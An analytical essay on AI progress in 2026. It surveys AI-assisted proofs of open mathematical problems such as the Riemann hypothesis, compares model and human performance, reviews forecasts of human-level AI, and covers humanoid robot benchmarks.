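The June results were out of date by August, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found them using about $2,000 worth of tokens. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) explains that they came from a single unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. OpenAI prompted the model to give a full solution even if the problem appeared to be open.

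*Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more within a day. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the solved problems, about a third, came with computer-checkable code. Those results are secure if the code states the right theorem. Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the papers, many of which are over 100 pages long. OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what kinds of mathematics are still difficult for it.

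### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came in November and concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The formula gives 37,607,950,281, which is only 38,263 too many.

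The Riemann hypothesis limits how far wrong this formula can be for any x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians can extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error, and the height of the wave grows roughly like x^β, where β is the real part of the zero. Riemann's hypothesis is that β is always exactly 1/2.

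If every zero has β = 1/2, the formula's error is always less than about √x × ln x / (8π), or 1.1 million when x is a trillion. For very large x, the formula then gets roughly the first half of the digits right. If even one zero had β = 0.9, only about the first tenth of the digits would eventually be reliable. Computers had found trillions of zeros with β = 1/2 and no exceptions, but there are infinitely many zeros, so checking a finite number of them cannot prove that all have β = 1/2.

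Before October, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with β arbitrarily close to 1. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proved that β stays at least a fixed distance below 1, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved it would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Anthropic's Claude had tried and failed to prove the full hypothesis in August, but it raised the share of zeros proven to have β = 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2% (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude in about six weeks.

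In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Thezvi reproduces Alpöge's account of how the proof works. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

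Finding repeated zeros normally involves differentiation, which can't be done to a whole number. Alpöge had an idea for getting around this in a toy problem and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts and suggested how long the chain should be. Theta lifts are operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

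The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, specialists confirmed that it was correct, proved Riemann's original statement and relied on no unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the code has since been reduced to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme compression.

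*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof the same day, after nearly 12 years of work without AI. This allows a comparison between one expert working alone and another working with Claude, but it does not show what Claude would have done without Alpöge.

Another major result, VP ≠ VNP, followed on 23 November. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum of all products that use exactly one number from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half the products have a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a 30 by 30 grid in tens of thousands of steps, while the standard fast method for the permanent needs tens of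 billions.

Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. According to therandomarchivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, Anthropic published a proof credited to Claude, with 70 pages of text and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Herbst (2026) explains in *167 Years, Then a Week* that computer scientists had long regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

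### The hundred most-discussed problems

Individual successes could be lucky, or companies could have picked problems that suited their models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) looked instead at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Of these, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

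The recent pace is equivalent to 64 problems a year, which is 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the average for 1992 to 2025. This pace cannot last, because the remaining 68 problems would all be solved in little more than a year. Some of the increase probably came from problems that suited the new models and were solved as soon as someone tried them.

Ranking problems by mentions favours old conjectures with well-known names, especially in large fields. It also favours statements that other theorems assume, such as the Riemann hypothesis, since every paper that relies on one has to mention it. Questions that a few specialists raised last year rank low, although mathematicians spend much of their time on questions like these. The ranking may also understate what people achieved in the past, because a conjecture proved after five years had little time to collect mentions.

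Companies also had good reason to focus on famous problems, because solving them brings the most publicity. This may help explain why 32% of djbinder's top 100 were solved in six months, while OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of its much longer list. The two figures are not directly comparable, because djbinder's figure covers several months of work by many people and models.

Among the top 300 problems in the analysis, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade. This weakens the objection that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Some of the year's early AI successes were refutations, including an OpenAI model's result in May on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A single counterexample can refute a conjecture, so a system that searches quickly might find one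 without much understanding, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

### What the human comparison is

OpenAI's 372 results from 4,000 problems amount to about 9%. We can't compare this with a human success rate, because nobody gave a group of mathematicians the same list, time and money. Mathematicians had solved none of the problems before the test, because the list included only unsolved ones.

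Testing a model only on problems that people have failed to solve can make it look better than people even when it isn't. Suppose mathematicians and a model can each solve 60 out of 100 problems, and whether one can solve a problem is independent of whether the other can. The mathematicians go first and leave 40 unsolved. The model then solves about 24 of those, so it appears better because the mathematicians solved none of the 40. First Proof has the opposite bias, because it used only problems that people had solved. A fair test would fix its list before anyone knew which problems people or models could solve, then give both the same time.

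Speed gives better evidence of a real advantage. On average, each of OpenAI's solutions took as much computation as about three hours of reasoning by a public model. If the failed attempts took as long, the model spent about 12,000 hours on the whole list, or 32 hours per result. If the failures took ten times as long, it spent about 300 hours per result, which is still less than two months of full-time work. A mathematician who made progress on a long-standing problem every two months would be among the most productive in history.

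The results are also stronger evidence of how the model compares with the best mathematicians than a test against a typical one would be. Leading specialists have usually worked on a well-known conjecture, so a system that solves it has done something none of them managed. OpenAI reported no progress on 91% of the problems, but this doesn't show that the model is worse than people, who had not solved them either.

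People and models produced many of the year's results together, and how much the person contributes varies. Alpöge, an expert in number theory, guided Claude towards a promising approach. Therandomarchivist describes Cinna Davis, a 16-year-old whose work with GPT-6.2 Astra had produced 168 proofs, counterexamples and partial solutions by late November. Of these, 87 had their stated results fully checked in Lean. Her problems are presumably much easier than Riemann's, but it would be hard to attribute most of that output to years of mathematical training.

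### Choosing problems, building theories and explaining results

Solving a problem that someone else has posed is only part of mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians. Even those who thought AI might eventually surpass people at every mathematical task objected to the idea that mathematics would then be "solved".

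There is little evidence on how well models choose problems. People drew up OpenAI's list and posed the questions in First Proof. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving things, but admit they have no concrete proposal for testing this ability. A mathematician with 45 years' experience, writing in Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026), cites compressed sensing, which lets a hospital scanner build an image from far fewer scans. It began with someone asking the right question, and the writer believes current models would not have known how to do that, which is a reasonable but untested guess.

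Building a theory is hard to test for a different reason. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) ranks one theorem as his second-best result even though its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. If a tester gave a model those preliminaries and asked for the proof, the model could pass without doing the most creative part. The value of new concepts may also take decades to become clear, whereas Lean can check a proof in a day. In the interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discuss how confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

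The Riemann proof may be the best evidence so far that models can contribute to new theory. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them probably requires new mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance he thought the full proof was completely different. Mathematicians need to understand the full proof better before they can judge how much of it is new and how much of the new work came from Claude.

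Tao was much less impressed by what the proof had taught people. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and he compared the approach to strip-mining. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor at Quanta Magazine, says in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) that people discover new tools and questions while struggling with a problem, while models "just skip to the end".

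These criticisms arise partly because mathematicians have had little time to study the proofs. Fields medallists have begun to understand the Riemann proof, according to Defector, and Masullo's 900-page draft would also take a long time to absorb. But First Proof found that even in shorter proofs, models often explained routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, or cited papers that did not contain the result they needed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's paper on computability theory was an exception. The referees thought it was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution, although it left out important citations.

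Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians now do. Results since then support his prediction for settling well-defined questions, but no test can yet show whether he is right about choosing questions and developing concepts.

### Why experiments make a difference

Success in mathematics depends heavily on checking answers quickly. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. With 5,000 independent attempts and a program that rejects every wrong one, it has a 99% chance of success. A chemist who had to spend a week in the laboratory on each attempt would need almost a century to make as many. Automatic checking also helps in training models by reinforcement learning, as it does in software.

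A proof settles a mathematical question, but a physical theory can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the world. Two such theories may agree on everything measured so far, and then only a new experiment can decide between them. Experiments can also mislead, because when a predicted effect does not appear, the theory may be false or the equipment may not be sensitive enough.

Defector argues that AI is advancing fastest in purely deductive fields, with theoretical computer science close behind mathematics. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on a problem that physicists haven't solved either is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the same ability does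 not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

Some of the ability to solve open mathematical problems should carry over to science, since scientists also derive the consequences of theories, look for contradictions and design algorithms. It should help most where a reliable simulation can replace an experiment, and least where progress depends on data that nobody has collected or on a new physical principle of the kind the Einstein test requires.

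## Forecasts of human-level AI

There are four main ways to forecast when AI will reach human level: surveying researchers, pooling estimates from people who forecast regularly, extending measured trends, and modelling how much AI will speed up AI research. The dates range from the next few years to the end of the century, partly because forecasters define "human-level" differently.

### Surveys of researchers

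The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls high-level machine intelligence.

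Each person gave three estimates, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. AI Impacts averages them. If three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50%, so the survey's forecast is 2047, although two of the three think human-level AI will probably come later.

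In the 2023 survey, respondents' combined forecast was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They were also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined forecast for that reached 50% in 2116.

These two dates contradict each other. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. Slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do. The order of the questions probably explains part of it. Before the question about all occupations, people estimated dates for particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may have made full automation harder to imagine. Also, only the first question included the assumption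 that science would continue without major disruption. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile their own answers.

AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042 for every task and by 2098 for every occupation, and that AI Impacts still does not know why the gap is so large. The 2016 survey put the date for every task at 2061, so the forecast moved 19 years earlier in eight years. About 10% of those invited replied, and the survey counted 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

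Forecasts of AI's abilities depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff know more about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will be powerful.

### Panels and forecasting sites

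The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys experts every month, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Its definition of AGI is much more specific than AI Impacts' and leaves out physical work. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

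The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The median member of each group thought AGI by then was 80% likely, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' conditional chance rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

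The Forecasting Research Institute's panel decides whether AGI exists by asking its own members, and this kind of question is easy to misread. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. Someone certain that the scenario won't happen could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its report after critics noticed the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

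Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Users spread their probability over possible dates, and the site combines their answers, giving recent ones more weight. Its "strong AGI" question requires an AI to have some physical skill, including the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reported a combined forecast of about November 2033 early that year, before the rapid progress of the summer and autumn.

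### Trends and the speed of AI research

A trend forecast requires a measure whose meaning stays the same over time, but it doesn't require an opinion about AGI. The projections from capability scores and time horizons are trend forecasts. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

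The odds of success rose from 1.5 to 1 (60%) to about 2.3 to 1 (70%), a factor of 1.56. If they kept rising at the same pace for another 18 quarters, they would reach about 11 to 1, or 92%. This projection uses odds because a straight line through the two percentages would pass 100% before 2030. Mertens and colleagues forecast 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030. Their standard is "minimally sufficient quality", which is much lower than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional.

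The last method concentrates on a single occupation, AI research. If AI can do that work, forecasters expect its other abilities to improve faster too. Let f be the share of research time that AI can take over and k the number of times faster it does that part. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With f = 0.9 and k = 10, research goes about 5.3 times as fast. If half of research time is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, f is at most 0.5 and the speed-up stays below 2, however fast the AI is. To get a date, a forecaster divides the years remaining at today's pace by the speed-up, so human-level AI that is nine years away at today's pace would be three years away at triple the pace. Since better AI also raises f and k, the forecaster has to repeat the calculation for each step.

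Nobody has measured f well. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of November, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. But code is only part of research, and a workday of agent effort may achieve much less than a researcher's workday.

In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in pace, so that two years would bring as much as 2018 to 2024 did. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, if AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. Among 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence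 Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

### Legg and Hassabis

Individual forecasts seldom come with a method, but people pay attention to those from Google DeepMind's founders, who see unreleased models and have been forecasting AGI for years. Shane Legg long gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder. In September he was still "comfortable" with the 50% figure, CNA reported. On 25 November he raised it to over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

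Demis Hassabis has shortened his forecast much more. In January 2026 he said AGI was five to ten years away (quoted at length in Marcus, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). By May his estimate was 2030, give or take a year. Later in the year he said it was two to three years away, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The middle of his range moved about four years closer in less than a year. He has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some caution.

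| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | When made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Cognitive tasks most people can do | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | Second half of 2026 | Two to three years |
| Mertens and colleagues | Most text-based tasks, adequately | July 2026 | 88–97% success by 2030 |
| Metaculus | A set of tests, some physical | Early 2026 | About November 2033 |
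| Expert panel | Non-physical work, better than 90th-percentile professionals | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Every task | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. Hassabis has one of the strictest standards and one of the earliest dates, while the expert panel has a lower standard and its date is more than 20 years later, so they must also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The age of the forecasts also matters. The panel answered in spring, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and AI Impacts' respondents answered more than a year before that.

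### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI models' scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to score 12.7% in June 2022 and about 52% in June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, close to what they had predicted for three years later.

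AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad surprised forecasters just as much. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard at the 2025 Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42.

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own as a member of the expert panel. He predicted higher AI scores than most of the panel did, but progress was still faster than he expected.

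| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
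| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | About 2054 (AI Impacts survey) | 2026 |

The last row shows the largest error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the expert panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, 14 years before that deadline. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

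Todd attributes his errors partly to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast values between the old trend and the new one. Because the misses largely repeat this one mistake across several benchmarks, they are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

Forecasts that AI would replace people have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions. Of the five settled by September, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman had forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. The site counts these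 as misses too. Amodei's forecast has since come true at his own company, but not necessarily across the industry.

The site picks the loudest claims, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of forecasters' accuracy. Todd found that developments AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He rates the scenario *AI 2027* as one of the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. He and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

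Most forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress were about scores and well-defined problems, while most that overestimated it were about whole jobs. This record is therefore hard to apply to AGI. It is a good reason to expect the panel's median forecast to move to an earlier date, particularly for work that a program can check, but a weaker reason to expect AI to do a professional's whole job on the same schedule.

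### Whether scaling is enough

In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better software for agents. All four have worked so far. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index has recently sped up, whereas one would expect it to slow if scaling were running out.

Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. In the poll, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might suffice and 19.4% thought they would. Yet 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must therefore have thought a breakthrough was needed without expecting a long wait.

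In April, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, yet he expects AGI within three years. Continual learning means learning on the job, as an employee does. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The best evidence that this limitation matters less than it seems comes from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games from its own stored reasoning and summaries. But a game is much shorter than a career, and nobody has shown that such notes can replace years of workplace experience.

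A related objection is that models need far more examples than people do. This is a central failing under François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. Astra's results count against the objection for short games, since it needed fewer moves than the human baseline, but that comparison excludes its enormous prior training. Robots still learn inefficiently by human standards. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it.

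Data may run short as well. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for such text because a model learns from its own attempts, but it does so mainly where a program can check those attempts. It helps much less with Epoch AI's own research plans and graphics, which someone has to read and judge.

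The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world now generates in a year, for only a modest gain. If he is right, that kind of training cannot keep growing at its past rate for long. But his figure assumes that efficiency stays the same, and developers often get more from each unit of computation, as OpenAI did on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by changing two settings.

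Money sets a similar limit. A training run that costs $1 billion today and triples in price every year would cost $1 trillion in a little over six years. Revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, which delays this limit but does not remove it. If growth in computation slows around 2030, forecasts that extend the current trend into the 2030s will give dates that are too early, unless AI has sped up research by then.

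Gary Marcus expects no AGI this decade. He agrees with Hassabis, who said in January that AI systems are "nowhere near" the inventiveness of Einstein or Picasso and that an AGI would also need physical intelligence. The mathematical proofs of the autumn weaken the claim about inventiveness, and the claim about physical intelligence is easier to test.

### Robots as a test of breadth

AI Impacts' definition of human-level AI and Hassabis's January definition include physical work, but Legg's and the expert panel's do not. Physical work is a useful test of breadth because foundation models learned mainly from text and images and had little direct practice at moving things.

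*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 trial in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then faced scenes with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 71.0, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

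Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, but its successes were spread very unevenly across tasks. It succeeded in all ten episodes each of crossing a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor, and in 21 of the other 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Grasping was the main difficulty. Every model that got a box onto a shelf squeezed it between the robot's palms.

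Artificial Analysis reported no human baseline. Most adults could load a washing machine by hand, but comparing that with the models' results would compare bodies as well as minds. A fairer test would have people operate the same simulated robot through its camera, with the same five practice runs and time limit. If they succeeded in 95 episodes, most of the gap would be due to the model. If they succeeded in 65, the robot's three-fingered hands and the simulation would be the main limits, and Astra would be close to human level at controlling this robot. Since the models worked by writing code, robotics programmers with the same practice would be a useful second comparison group.

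Some evidence suggests that robots' software is weaker than their hardware. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them remotely, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). The hardware was good enough for bartending when a person operated it. Anthropic found in July that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and could not control humanoids without a controller trained beforehand.

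Longer jobs are harder still. In Robots' Last Exam, released three days after the Artificial Analysis trial, nine models attempted 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none finished any workflow when controlling a simulated robot body. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five when controlling free-floating grippers instead. It also succeeded at 46 of 80 separate steps, or 57.5%. At that rate, a workflow of five independent steps would succeed about 6% of the time, so failing all 16 workflows doesn't mean the models can do nothing useful.

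Simulations probably overstate what robots can do. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in controlled simulations but safely completed only about 12% of household tasks in real homes, according to ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%"* (2026). Epoch AI says that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, and that success in one setting may not carry over to another.

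Robots' physical skills are also uneven. In August a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has, but picking up a can of drink is still difficult for robots. Understanding AI expects the remaining problems, including learning on the job and working for hours without a breakdown, to take many years and perhaps decades to solve.

That may be right, but robotics has also advanced faster than forecast. The roboticist in Scientific American designed his tasks to be too hard for the robots of the time. He thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch. Robots did both within months using only cameras, and he now says he "wildly underestimated" what was possible.
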